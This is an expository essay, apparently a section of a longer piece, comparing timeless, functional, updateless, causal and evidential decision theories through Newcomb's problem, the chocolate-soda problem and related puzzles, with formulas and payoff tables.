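To apply this to a person, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that others can copy exactly. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy Andy and Andy's surroundings. They play the copy a recording that explains Newcomb's problem and says, as the rules require, that they have already either filled box B or left it empty. If the copy takes only box B, they put a million dollars in the real box B. At 8 a.m. Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

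An observer who knew every detail of Andy's state at 7 a.m. might still not know which boxes Andy will take, since that would mean working through all of Andy's reasoning. But the observer would know that Andy and the copy will choose alike. Inspecting their common starting point leaves the two choices correlated, as inspecting the calculators did with the displays, and the graph again needs an output node:

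box B ← copy's choice ← output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice

Anyone who thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box must also think box B is 60% likely to be full. This is true whether an onlooker or Andy himself makes the estimate, so Andy can use the same graph for other players and for his own choice, whereas the causal decision theorist Bob needed two.

Yudkowsky stresses that one can accept the graph as an account of what to believe without accepting any particular rule for using it to choose. A causal decision theorist could draw the output node, delete the arrow from it to Andy's choice, set the choice directly, and take both boxes as before. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), one instead sets the output node rather than the physical act. Setting the output to "one box" sets both Andy's choice and the copy's choice, because arrows run from the output node to both.

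Yudkowsky argues for moving the cut because cutting at the act makes the chooser imagine a world they can see is impossible, one in which Andy and the copy both carry out the same computation without error but get different answers. This is like imagining that 678 × 987 equals 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

Yudkowsky also gives the causal theorist's answer, which is that an outside force the predictor had not foreseen could press Andy's button, and then taking one box might well bring nothing. This world is consistent, but the act in it no longer comes from Andy's reasoning, so it corresponds to a calculator with a damaged display. A person wondering which boxes to take is usually not wondering what would happen if their hand slipped, and Schwarz had a similar doubt about treating acts as twitches. For the act to still come from the reasoning, the reasoning must also lead to that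 act in the imagined world.

When a person's computation has only one instance, intervening on its output instead of on the act makes no difference, because setting the output sets the act and everything else follows from the act. More exactly, Yudkowsky and Soares say that conditioning on the act, intervening on the act and intervening on the output all give the same expected utility if everything correlated with the act is an effect of it. Most everyday choices roughly meet this condition.

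### The 2009 recipe

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* reduces the theory to three steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.
2. Condition on the known initial state of one's own decision computation, which screens off the factors that led to it. (In the soda problem these would include the soda.)
3. To evaluate each act, intervene on the node for the output of that computation, and work out the expected utility.

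The post then gives a formula. In slightly tidier notation, the computation returns

argmax over *a* of Σ U(o) × P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of universe)

"Argmax over *a*" means the act *a* that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The sum runs over the outcomes *o*, and U(o) is the utility of outcome *o*. The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". To find P(X = x □→ Y | Z), one sets node X in the graph to the value *x* by surgery and reads off the probability of Y given the background facts Z. X is the output of "this computation", meaning the one evaluating the formula, and Z is everything else in the model.

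With D for the output node and *z* for the background facts, the expected utility of an act becomes

EU(a) = Σ u(x) × p(x | do(D = a), z)

which is the causal formula with do(a) replaced by do(D = a). The utilities and the averaging are as before, and so is the method of deleting arrows. What has changed is the graph and the place of the cut.

The post claims that this solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems its author had seen in the literature, provided that one sets up the graph correctly, which is a large proviso. The post also lists kinds of computation that the theory couldn't yet represent in a graph, including ones that are only uncertainly correlated and ones that reason about another computation without running it. This gap is easy to miss in the philosophers' puzzles because the story supplies the causal structure. The 2010 paper did not close the gap, since it describes the procedure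 in words and puts off the formal algorithm. Yudkowsky wanted that algorithm to include extra steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, the requirement that a choice still look best to someone who has settled on it.

### The formula of functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) states the rule as a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares set it beside a version of the causal formula in the same notation:

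CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over *a* of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over *a* of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

P is the chooser's probability distribution, and *x* is what the chooser has observed. G is a graph that, for CDT, shows what causes what. For FDT, it must also show what depends on the output of which mathematical function. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its probability-weighted average under the conditions after the bar. Act and Obs are the variables for the physical act and the observations. In the FDT formula, the quotation marks enclose the name of the variable in the chooser's model that represents FDT's output for the inputs P, G and *x*. Because *x* is part of that name, "FDT(P, G, y)" would be a different variable.

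CDT conditions on an observation *x*, whereas FDT puts *x* in the name of the node it intervenes on and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two methods lead to different choices in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor has put $1 million in box B only if she predicted that the chooser, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. When the chooser sees two full boxes, CDT treats the million as given and recommends taking both. FDT selects the output of "FDT on seeing two full boxes" that has the best consequences on average. If that output is to take both, the predictor has probably foreseen it and left box B empty, so an FDT chooser takes only box B and leaves the visible $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes here, but reply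 that in 99 cases out of 100, a person inclined to do so would never have seen a full box B.

That reply explains why someone would want, before the game, to be an FDT chooser. A critic can still say that the person now looking at the million would gain by taking the thousand too. They disagree about whether to judge an output by all the situations that depend on it or only by the one the chooser has observed. Using an output node doesn't settle this, because one could intervene on the node and also condition on *x*.

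Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a formula without the graph G. They first write it with an operator called "true", which would take any logical or mathematical statement and adjust P to a scenario where that statement holds. Nobody knows how to define such an operator, so they ask for a graph instead and reuse Pearl's do. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no comparable account exists for arrows that come out of mathematical functions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Until somebody solves it, we can use the formula to derive what follows from a graph, but two people who draw different graphs of the same situation have no agreed way to find out who is right.

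### How a procedure can refer to its own output

Both formulas refer to the output of the procedure that is evaluating them, so it seems that the procedure could never finish. It has to work out what would follow from its output before it can choose, but it can't compute that output without choosing. A program that simply ran itself to find its output would indeed call itself forever.

The formulas avoid this because they never ask what the output *is*. Suppose the options are chocolate and vanilla. The procedure writes "chocolate" at the output node, follows the arrows from there, and works out the average utility. It then erases this, writes "vanilla" at the same node, and works out the average again. Finally it compares the two averages and returns the flavour with the higher one. The surgery has removed whatever would normally fix the value of the node, so the procedure has no reason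 to run itself to fill it in. Two options take two passes, and ten options take ten. (At most one of the values it writes can be the real output of the computation, so the others describe something mathematically impossible, which is a difficulty of another kind.)

The procedure does not need a forecast of its own choice either, because intervening on a node works the same way however probable the value is. Conditioning, by contrast, is undefined when the value has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential chooser who is already certain of taking one box therefore cannot evaluate taking two.

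The model P must contain a variable called "FDT(P, G, x)", so a description of the model has to fit inside the model. A programming technique called quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, makes this possible without an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. A quine is a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from anywhere. It consists of a passage of text stored as data and instructions for printing that passage twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks as data. The two printed copies together make up the whole program.

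Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick always works. His second recursion theorem says that if F is any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some further input *y*, then there is a program *e* such that, for every *y*, running *e* on *y* gives the same result as F(e, y). So for anything one can compute from a program's text, there is a program that computes it from its own text. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to show that the reference to "FDT(P, G, x)" inside P is harmless. The theorem guarantees that a procedure can have the right label for its output node, but it does not help determine the arrows leading out of that node.

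### Dai's version without a graph

Wei Dai posted a related proposal, which uses no causal graph, a few days before Yudkowsky's recipe appeared. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) puts the reader in the place of a program with source code S. The program receives a string X, which contains all its memories and everything it has sensed, and must return a string Y. To choose Y, the reader considers what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string Z.

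Any program that calls S with the input X would get Y back, and its later steps would differ accordingly. The effects extend to programs that never call S. If another program S′ has different code but always returns the same output as S, then whatever calls S′ is affected too. The same goes for a program that returns only the first character of what S returns. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, which has S somewhere inside it as a subroutine. A chooser who doesn't know which program the universe is can care about a whole list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. Let *E* be a combined history of how all of them run, and U(E) its utility. S then returns

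argmax over Y of Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where P_Y(E) is the probability of the history *E* if S returns Y on the input X. These probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". That is a placeholder. It does the job that the graph does in FDT, and Dai says openly that how to reason under mathematical uncertainty is an unsolved problem.

As in FDT, the chooser doesn't update on what it has seen. This often makes no difference, because parts of the world that never call S with the input X, and don't otherwise depend on its answer, are the same for every Y and so don't affect the choice. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The program must state the probability of red before each draw, and earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The output with the best average score is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first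 and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn. Ordinary updating would give the same answers.

In another of Dai's examples, known as counterfactual mugging, a program that does not update can lose money. The program starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads she asks the program for the $100. On tails she gives it $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. If she predicts perfectly, paying leaves the program with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. So the program pays, even after it learns that the coin has landed heads. The same disagreement arises in the transparent Newcomb problem, but there the program still leaves with the million dollars it can see.

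Dai's 2009 program chooses an output for one input at a time, which Dai later recognized as a fault. Suppose that two copies of a program receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must answer A or B, and they win only if their answers differ. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer A to B, since the right answer depends on what the program returns for the other number. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, Dai's February 2010 post, corrects this by having the program choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Two of the four possible mappings win, "A for 1 and B for 2" and the reverse. Both copies choose the same one by a fixed tie-breaking rule, and each then looks up the output for its own number. The earlier version could also win if its mathematical intuition happened to pair the numbers with the right letters, but the coordination would then come from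 that intuition rather than from the decision rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they also prefer to choose mappings, or policies, but write their formula with single acts because none of their examples needs more. The two approaches still differ on how to suppose that a computation has a given output. Dai's post gave rise to updateless decision theory, and LessWrong's entry *updateless decision theory* describes the theory's first version as the evidential formula without the observations. The entry also quotes Soares recalling that Dai did not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs and hoped for a method based on conditioning.

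### Where to cut

Salamon's *Decision theory*, posted in September 2009, considers a cut at the output of the algorithm, in addition to cuts at the physical act and at the innards. Two situations are enough to tell the three cuts apart. One is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has scanned the chooser's brain. The other is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The other player here is a stranger who has never examined the chooser but very probably runs the same algorithm.

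| Node the chooser sets | What the chooser imagines changing | Predictor with a brain scan | Stranger with the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical act | What the body does | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Innards | The machinery that produces the act | Takes one box | Defects |
| Output | The result of the computation | Takes one box | Cooperates |

Of the three nodes, only the output has an arrow to the stranger's choice.

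Like the other cuts, a cut at the output ignores correlations with anything that isn't downstream of it. A commenter on *Decision theory* gives an example where this seems right. The predictor doesn't simulate anyone and only looks at a dot on each player's forehead. Everyone with a red dot has had a mental defect that makes them answer "one box" to every question. Everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain, and everyone with a working brain has taken both boxes. The predictor fills box B for players with red dots and is never wrong. As long as the dot isn't an effect of the player's innards, none of the three nodes has an arrow to it, and all three choosers take both boxes. The dot has the same role for these players as the soda has for the drinker.

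## Why the soda does not bear on the output

The coloured dot accompanies a player's choice without helping to produce it. The soda does help to produce the drinker's choice, and nine in ten drinkers eat the flavour that matches their soda. So a drinker needs some reason to leave the soda out of the comparison between the flavours. TDT supplies one by holding that the drinker chooses an output, not a physical act. The argument has five steps:

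1. The drinker chooses the output of a particular computation, and that output is a mathematical fact, like the product of 678 and 987.
2. No drink can alter a mathematical fact.
3. The graph therefore has no arrow from the soda to the output node.
4. It has no arrow from the output node to the soda either, because the program that assigned the sodas did not work out what the drinker would choose.
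5. So the probability of each soda stays the same whether one supposes that the output is vanilla or that it is chocolate.

Intervening on a node affects only what lies downstream of it. No arrow runs from the output to the soda, and that alone shows that intervening on the output does not affect the soda. There is also no arrow from the soda to the output, so a timeless chooser, who intervenes on the output, does not have to cut the soda off from the choice as a causal chooser does. The soda's arrow to the physical choice stays in place.

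The experimenters' pseudo-random program is a computation too, so a full graph would include an output node for it. Nobody has any reason to expect its output to go with the drinker's. (It would be different if the experimenters had assigned the sodas by simulating each drinker, since the drinker's output node would then have an arrow to the soda.)

The second step may seem to imply that thinking cannot alter the output any more than a drink can. Yudkowsky accepts this when discussing a version of Newcomb's problem that Martin Gardner published in 1974. In it, box B contains a large number written on a slip of paper, and the chooser wins the million if the number is prime. Gardner pointed out that nobody can make a prime number composite by an act of will, and Yudkowsky adds that nobody can change their own decision either. An egg changes if it is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight,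 but a decision only ever has one result. Deliberating determines that result without changing it, much as doing a multiplication determines what a person writes down as the answer. The soda, by contrast, can affect which computation a drinker carries out, or whether the drinker's body acts on the result, but not what a given computation returns.

None of this removes the soda from the model. Let *s* be the probability that the drinker had the Chocolate Soda, D the output node, and *d* a flavour. With utility in dollars,

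EU(d) = $1,000,000 × s + $1,000 × p(eats vanilla | do(D = d))

The soda alone determines whether the drinker gets the million, so the million adds the same amount to the value of both outputs, and only the thousand makes a difference between them. This holds even though the million is worth far more than the thousand, and a drinker who learned that they had drunk the Chocolate Soda would have good reason to celebrate.

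Yudkowsky and Soares treat the smoking lesion the same way. Their chooser assigns the same probability *p* of cancer to smoking and to refraining. If half the population had the lesion, *p* would be 50%, and smoking would be worth $501,000 against $500,000 for refraining. These are also the values CDT gives to vanilla and chocolate. Yudkowsky and Soares call the correlation between smoking and cancer "merely statistical", because the cancer does not depend on any evaluation of the smoker's future decisions. That explains why the output has no arrow to the cancer, but not how the lesion gets people to smoke.

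The soda problem has the same gap. The soda must influence the choice somehow, and the five steps show only that it does not do so by changing the output of a given computation. It might supply an input to the drinker's algorithm, select which computation the drinker carries out, or override the output before the drinker acts on it. Yudkowsky describes the influence as a strong desire that the drinker cannot detect, which fits all three. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, he finds the 90% figure plausible because people are so good at rationalising an answer they already prefer, which hints that the soda works through the drinker's reasoning.

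### The soda as an input

Suppose that each soda produces a craving, and that the drinker's algorithm takes the craving as an input along with the prizes:

million ← soda → craving → choice → thousand

An algorithm can return different outputs for different inputs, so the two sodas lead to two different computations: the algorithm given a craving for chocolate, and the same algorithm given a craving for vanilla. Each computation has its own output node with an arrow to the choice, and the soda has no arrow to either node. The craving determines which of the two outputs the drinker acts on.

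If the drinker can feel the craving, they can condition on it, and their choice then gives no further evidence about the soda. Suppose they notice a craving for chocolate and conclude there is a 90% chance that they had the Chocolate Soda. Choosing vanilla then has an expected value of $901,000, and choosing chocolate has one of $900,000. The recipe in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* relies on the same kind of screening off to justify surgery on the output.

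But participants in the trial cannot feel the craving. It still affects what their algorithm returns, so a drinker in this position doesn't know which of the two computations they are carrying out. They can deal with this by choosing a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, as in Wei Dai's 2010 proposal. Two possible cravings and two flavours allow four mappings. If the craving always matches the soda, their average payoffs are:

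| Output given a craving for chocolate | Output given a craving for vanilla | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Vanilla | $501,000 |
| Chocolate | Vanilla | $500,500 |
| Vanilla | Chocolate | $500,500 |
| Chocolate | Chocolate | $500,000 |

The best mapping returns vanilla for every input, so the drinker doesn't need to know which input they have.

People who follow their cravings use the mapping in the second row, and on average they earn $500 less than people who always eat vanilla. The half who eat chocolate all had the Chocolate Soda, and each of them would have received $1,001,000 if their algorithm had returned vanilla for that craving. Chocolate looks more attractive under this mapping than under any other because the flavour reveals the soda with certainty, so everyone who eats chocolate gets a million dollars and everyone who eats vanilla gets a thousand.

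The ranking assumes that the drinker cares only about money. If a craving for chocolate made the chocolate ice cream worth an extra $2,000 in enjoyment, the best mapping would return chocolate for that craving. It would do so because of the enjoyment, and the million would still play no part in the comparison.

Yudkowsky also calls vanilla "Gloria's decision". Gloria is an imaginary chooser who works out what lottery over outcomes goes with each decision, then makes the decision with the best lottery. In the soda problem, a decision for vanilla goes with an even chance of $1,001,000 or $1,000, and a decision for chocolate goes with an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing. This method reaches the answer quickly, but it assumes that the odds of each soda are the same for both decisions. An evidential chooser would dispute that assumption, so Gloria's method can't replace the argument about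 arrows.

### The soda as a selector

An upstream cause might give people different ways of deciding, not just different inputs. Yudkowsky discusses such a case, the gum problem, in which carriers of the gene CGTA tend both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although gum protects everyone.

In a population of causal choosers, everyone who had read the studies would chew gum, whether or not they had the gene CGTA, so chewing would not be a sign of the gene among them. Yudkowsky therefore imagines a different human history, in which most people are evidential choosers by instinct. When the first tables of clinical outcomes appear, some 50,000 years ago, people start to avoid gum to convince themselves that they lack the gene. Then a mutation turns carriers of CGTA, and only carriers, into a different kind of decision theorist. Louie, the hero of the story, has this mutation.

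Call the evidential computation E and the carriers' computation X. E returns "avoid gum" and X returns "chew gum". The graph has five arrows:

- CGTA → abscesses
- CGTA → decision
- output of E → decision
- output of X → decision
- decision → abscesses

CGTA is the selector, so the decision depends only on X in carriers and only on E in people without the gene. No arrow runs from the gene to the output of either computation, so inheriting CGTA makes a person's brain carry out X without affecting what X returns.

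The graph represents all carriers as instances of a single computation, although Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum and Norman asks whether Norman should. Yudkowsky justifies this by arguing that the two questions become the same if Mary and Norman each ask, "Should I chew gum?"

Anyone who accepts the graph, including Louie, should believe that if Louie decides to chew gum, he probably has the gene and will probably get an abscess, and that if he decides not to, he probably lacks the gene and will probably avoid one. But they should also believe that carriers would get more abscesses if X returned "avoid gum", and that non-carriers would get fewer if E returned "chew gum". Neither supposition changes the probability that a given person has the gene.

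These beliefs are consistent, and the death rates from the second gum study show how they bear on the choice. Let *g* be Louie's credence that he has the gene. If he supposes that the computation he is carrying out, whichever it is, returns one answer or the other, his chance of dying is:

- Chew gum: 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g)
- Avoid gum: 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g)

Chewing gum lowers Louie's risk by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on *g*. He might notice that an evidential chooser would not reason this way, and conclude from this that he almost certainly carries the gene. That would be terrible news, but gum would then help him more than it would help anyone without the gene, cutting his risk from 99% to 89%.

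An evidential chooser in Louie's place might think, "If only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene." Yudkowsky objects that this chooser is imagining one carrier deciding differently while all the others decide as before. If they all carry out X, X would then have two different outputs. To be consistent, the chooser must imagine all the carriers avoiding gum together. E already returns "avoid gum", so nobody in this world chews, and avoiding gum is no longer a sign of anything. The same number of people have the gene, but 99% of them die instead of 89%.

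The soda could be a selector too. Suppose that people who drink the Chocolate Soda carry out a computation K, and people who drink the Vanilla Soda carry out a computation L. A drinker with credence *s* in the Chocolate Soda has the same credence in carrying out K. If they are carrying out K, vanilla would bring them $1,001,000 and chocolate $1,000,000. If they are carrying out L, vanilla would bring them $1,000 and chocolate nothing. The averages are:

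- Vanilla: $1,001,000s + $1,000(1 − s) = $1,000,000s + $1,000
- Chocolate: $1,000,000s + $0(1 − s) = $1,000,000s

Vanilla is worth $1,000 more than chocolate for every value of *s*. The drinker may use anything they know to set *s*, including facts about how they reason, as long as they use the same value for both flavours. EDT instead uses *s* = 0.9 to value chocolate at $900,000 and *s* = 0.1 to value vanilla at $101,000. Each figure is a fair estimate for someone with that credence. But the $799,000 difference between them comes from comparing a person who probably had the Chocolate Soda with one who probably did not, though either of them would gain $1,000 by switching from chocolate to vanilla.

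### The soda as an override

The soda might also interfere with the act without affecting the reasoning. Yudkowsky discusses brain seizures that occasionally make people do something other than what they decided, and treats them as chance events between the decision and its effects. A seizure is not part of the decision because the person does not control it, but a sensible person would allow for the risk when making plans, and so would a causal chooser.

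Applied to the soda, this gives a graph in which the choice has two parents:

million ← soda → choice ← output of the drinker's computation

The choice again has an arrow to the thousand dollars. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the soda overrides the output and makes the drinker eat the matching flavour. In all other cases the drinker eats whatever their computation returned. Half the participants had each soda. If the output is vanilla, the drinker will miss out on the thousand dollars only if they had the Chocolate Soda and it overrides the output, which has a chance of q/2. If the output is chocolate, they will get the thousand only if they had the Vanilla Soda and it overrides the output, which also has a chance of q/2. So the two outputs are worth:

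- Vanilla: $500,000 + $1,000 × (1 − q/2)
- Chocolate: $500,000 + $1,000 × q/2

Vanilla's advantage is $1,000(1 − *q*). It shrinks as overrides become more common and disappears when *q* reaches 1, because the output then has no influence on what anyone eats.

Take *q* = 0.8 as an illustration. (Yudkowsky gives no such figure.) Vanilla is then worth $500,600 and chocolate $500,400. Now imagine 2,000 participants whose computations are evenly split between the two flavours:

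| Output of the computation | Soda | People | Eat chocolate | Eat vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Chocolate Soda | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Vanilla | Vanilla Soda | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Chocolate | Chocolate Soda | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Chocolate | Vanilla Soda | 500 | 100 | 400 |

These invented numbers reproduce the statistics of the trial. Of the 1,000 people who eat chocolate, 900 had the Chocolate Soda, and of the 1,000 who eat vanilla, 900 had the Vanilla Soda. Other mechanisms could produce the same percentages, and whether the percentages apply to a particular drinker depends on which mechanism produced them.

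Of the 1,000 people whose computations return vanilla, 600 eat vanilla and 400 eat chocolate. Among those who eat vanilla, 100 had the Chocolate Soda, or 1/6. All 400 who eat chocolate had it, because nothing else could have stopped them from eating vanilla. The act is therefore strong evidence about the soda, but the output is no evidence, because half of the people whose computations return vanilla had the Chocolate Soda, as did half of those whose computations return chocolate.

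The soda and the output are independent causes of which flavor the drinker eats, and independent causes become correlated for somebody who has seen their shared effect. A drinker who decides on vanilla but ends up eating chocolate can infer that the Chocolate Soda overrode their decision and that they will receive a million dollars. They could not have brought this about by deciding on chocolate, because the chance of the Chocolate Soda is 50% before they eat, whichever flavor they decide on. If they decided on chocolate and then ate it, the chance would rise only to 5/6, since they would also have eaten chocolate after the Vanilla Soda unless it overrode their decision.

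An evidential chooser can accept all this and still choose vanilla by conditioning on the decision instead of the act. Since the decision is not evidence about the soda, vanilla is worth $200 more. So if the soda works only by override, the argument against EDT is really an argument against evaluating a decision by using the hand's movement as evidence. The selector model is harder for EDT because the upstream cause influences the decision itself.

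### Who is deciding?

A critic can also use the selector model to challenge the five steps. What K and L return are mathematical facts, but the flavour that "the output of my computation" refers to depends on whether the speaker is carrying out K or L, and the soda determines which. If K returns chocolate and L returns vanilla, a drinker who finds that their own computation has returned chocolate learns that they are carrying out K and will get the million. The critic can ask why someone who doesn't yet know which computation they are carrying out shouldn't prefer chocolate for this reason.

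*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* replies, following an earlier post on moral responsibility, that education and upbringing determine who makes a decision, but the decision is still up to that person. In the theory's terms, a chooser conditions on the starting state of their computation, which settles who is deciding, and then intervenes on its output, which settles what they decide. On this view, the soda determines whether the person who walks into the room with the ice cream is carrying out K or L, and that person then determines what their computation returns.

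Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction. Their chooser asks what would happen if the same decision process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if they used a different process. A person who had the Vanilla Soda and is carrying out L therefore supposes that L returns chocolate. In that case, they eat chocolate and go home with nothing. To picture themselves with the million, they would have to imagine that they had been carrying out K all along and so had drunk a different soda.

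Everyone who has K gets rich, but that does not make K the better computation to have. Suppose a surgeon replaced L with K in somebody who had already drunk the Vanilla Soda. The patient would eat chocolate, lose the thousand dollars and get nothing in return. They should wish they had drunk the other soda. Yudkowsky makes the same point about gum. People without CGTA do better than carriers whatever either group decides, so a carrier who chews gum may wish for different genes but has no reason to wish for a different way of deciding.

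A related worry is that the drinker has nothing left to settle if the soda explains the choice. Yudkowsky traces this worry to a picture in which physical causes compete with the person to produce the decision. But a person is part of the physical world, and physical causes can produce a decision through the person's reasoning. Yudkowsky compares psychology to aerodynamics. Engineers can explain how an aeroplane flies without mentioning atoms, and their explanation doesn't compete with a physicist's explanation in terms of atoms. This reply works well when the soda supplies an input or selects a computation, because the drinker's reasoning then produces the choice. The worry is justified when the soda overrides the output, because what the drinker has settled then doesn't determine what they eat.

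The reply relies on a boundary between the person and the causes that act on them, and it is not always clear where to draw it. Suppose a drinker starts by comparing the prizes, and partway through the soda makes some weak reason for chocolate seem compelling. One could describe the soda as supplying an input, as switching the drinker to another computation, or as damaging an instance of the original one. The theory does not determine which description is right. The description affects how much the output is worth and whether the drinker's decision is evidence about the soda, but vanilla is the better choice under all three.

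The reply faces a harder case if K consists of picking chocolate without further thought, so that nobody carrying out K would ever consider an argument for vanilla. If only the Vanilla Soda left people able to follow such an argument to its conclusion, a drinker who found it convincing could infer that they had drunk the Vanilla Soda and would not get the million. Their credence *s* would fall to zero, making vanilla worth $1,000 and chocolate worth nothing. They might well wish they had never been convinced, but rejecting the argument now would cost them the $1,000 without changing which soda they drank.

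## Whether other drinkers' choices are evidence about one's own soda

Vanilla is the better choice however the soda works, as long as the drinker thinks they are equally likely to have drunk the Chocolate Soda whichever flavour they choose. An evidential chooser rejects this condition because 90% of the earlier subjects who ate chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and it seems reasonable for someone about to eat chocolate to assume the same odds. Whether those odds apply to the drinker depends on who the earlier subjects were and how they chose.

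### The case for chocolate

The case for chocolate comes from *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong post by Pallas. Pallas argues that a reader can use a study to predict their own choice only if the study describes its subjects correctly and the reader chooses in the same way the subjects did. The gum study may fail the second condition, because its subjects may never have heard of the gene. In that case they weren't considering what chewing would reveal about it, and Pallas agrees that an informed reader should chew gum. If the subjects knew about the gene and reasoned about it as the reader does, Pallas thinks the reader should abstain.

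The soda drinker is in the same trial as the earlier subjects. Yudkowsky doesn't say that those subjects knew less about the sodas or the prizes, and Pallas thinks a participant has no reason to assume they did. If they knew the same facts and considered the same arguments, their record applies to this drinker too.

Let *p* be the share of each soda's drinkers who then eat the matching flavour. With these prizes, an evidential chooser prefers chocolate if *p* is above 0.5005.

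Because this threshold is so low, an evidential chooser may have reason to eat chocolate even if they think they are probably unlike the earlier subjects. Suppose the soda has no influence on 999 subjects in every thousand, who split evenly between the flavours, and the remaining one always eats the matching flavour. Then *p* is exactly 0.5005. So an evidential chooser should still eat chocolate if they think there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the soda makes them choose the matching flavour.

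Pallas also imagines someone playing a million times with *p* at 0.999999. Pallas expects a player who eats chocolate every time to win the million dollars in 999,999 games, for a total of $999,999,000,000, and a player who eats vanilla every time to collect a million payments of $1,000 and win the million dollars once, for a total of $1,001,000,000. By this reckoning, the evidential player ends up with 999 times as much money.

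### What the statistics require

These totals can't be right if a program assigns the sodas at random. The earlier subjects split evenly between the flavours, and any other group with the same 90% figures must do so too. If a share *x* of the group eats chocolate and half of the group had the Chocolate Soda, the law of total probability requires that

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.5

With *p* in place of 0.9, the equation rearranges to

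(2p − 1)(2x − 1) = 0

So either the group splits evenly between the flavours, or *p* is 50% and the flavour is no evidence about the soda.

A player who eats chocolate in all million games has x = 1, will get the Chocolate Soda in about half of them, and will win about $500 billion. A player who always eats vanilla will win the big prize just as often and collect another $1 billion. Pallas took the value of *p* from people whose choices varied with their soda and applied it to a player whose choice never varies.

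A defender of chocolate could reply that nobody could stick to one flavour with *p* at 0.999999, because the Vanilla Soda would almost always make them eat vanilla. But then the player isn't following the evidential advice in half the games. They will eat chocolate after the Chocolate Soda and vanilla after the Vanilla Soda, and win about $500.5 billion whichever rule they believe in.

The 90% figures also limit how many of the earlier subjects could have had a settled answer, meaning that they would have eaten the same flavour after either soda. In the trial, 90% of Chocolate Soda drinkers ate chocolate, and only 10% of Vanilla Soda drinkers did. Because the program assigned the sodas at random, people with a settled answer add equally to both percentages. The gap of 80 percentage points must come from the other subjects, so the soda affected which flavour at least 80% of all subjects ate.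 At most 20% could have been people who reliably carry out one computation with one output.

Pallas has another example, in which the correlation is perfect. A predictor who is never wrong announces that everyone who presses button A carries a gene that lets people live to 100 on average, and that everyone who presses button B carries a gene that kills them at about 40. Pallas would press A, and thinks that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should do the same. A commenter replies that the right choice depends on how the predictor manages to be right every time, and lists three ways:

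- She offers the buttons only to people whose way of deciding already fits their genes. Pressing A then works as a free genetic test, but it doesn't cure anyone.
- She manipulates people's answers. Carriers of the bad gene then press B whatever they had resolved to do.
- She alters people's genes to fit the choice that she foresees. Only in this case does the commenter see a reason to commit to A.

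The soda problem does not resemble the third case, because the experimenters did not assign the sodas by predicting each drinker's choice.

### Committing before the soda

Someone who commits to a flavour in advance has the kind of settled answer that breaks the correlation. An evidential chooser would commit to vanilla before the experimenters hand out the sodas but choose chocolate in the room, which Yudkowsky called inconsistent. He also uses commitments to show that the soda problem differs from Newcomb's problem. Evidential and causal choosers both want to commit to one box before the predictor examines anyone, and to vanilla before anyone drinks a soda. The two rules therefore agree in advance on one box and vanilla, but neither recommends that combination at the moment of choice.

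Pallas's answer to the charge of inconsistency depends on who else can commit to a choice in advance. If only this drinker can, the earlier subjects' record no longer applies, because they chose under the soda's influence and this drinker will not. An evidential chooser therefore commits to vanilla. Pallas considers this a different decision problem, so giving a different answer is not inconsistent. If all the earlier subjects also committed and the 90% figures still hold, a person who commits to vanilla a million times should expect to have drunk the Vanilla Soda 900,000 times. An evidential chooser would then commit to chocolate in advance and also choose it in the room, so their advice would not change.

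The second case doesn't fit the trial. The program assigns the sodas after the commitments and without regard to them, so a person who commits to vanilla a million times will get each soda about 500,000 times. If a long record showed a 90% match among people who kept their commitments, the sensible conclusion would be that something was reading those commitments. Another commenter says that if everyone who drank a certain soda went on to eat vanilla, a person who had tried to commit to chocolate beforehand would find themselves giving up the commitment after drinking that soda.

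Pallas's first case is coherent and defends EDT against the charge of inconsistency. But in making it, Pallas also concedes that the record doesn't apply to someone whose choice no longer depends on the soda. That could be true of a drinker who has made no formal commitment but would work out the same answer after either soda.

### People who reason alike

Among causal choosers who have all read the gum studies, chewing isn't a sign of the gene either. If only some people have read them, Yudkowsky adds a variable for having read them. Chewing may still be a sign of the gene in the population as a whole, but not among those who have read the studies.

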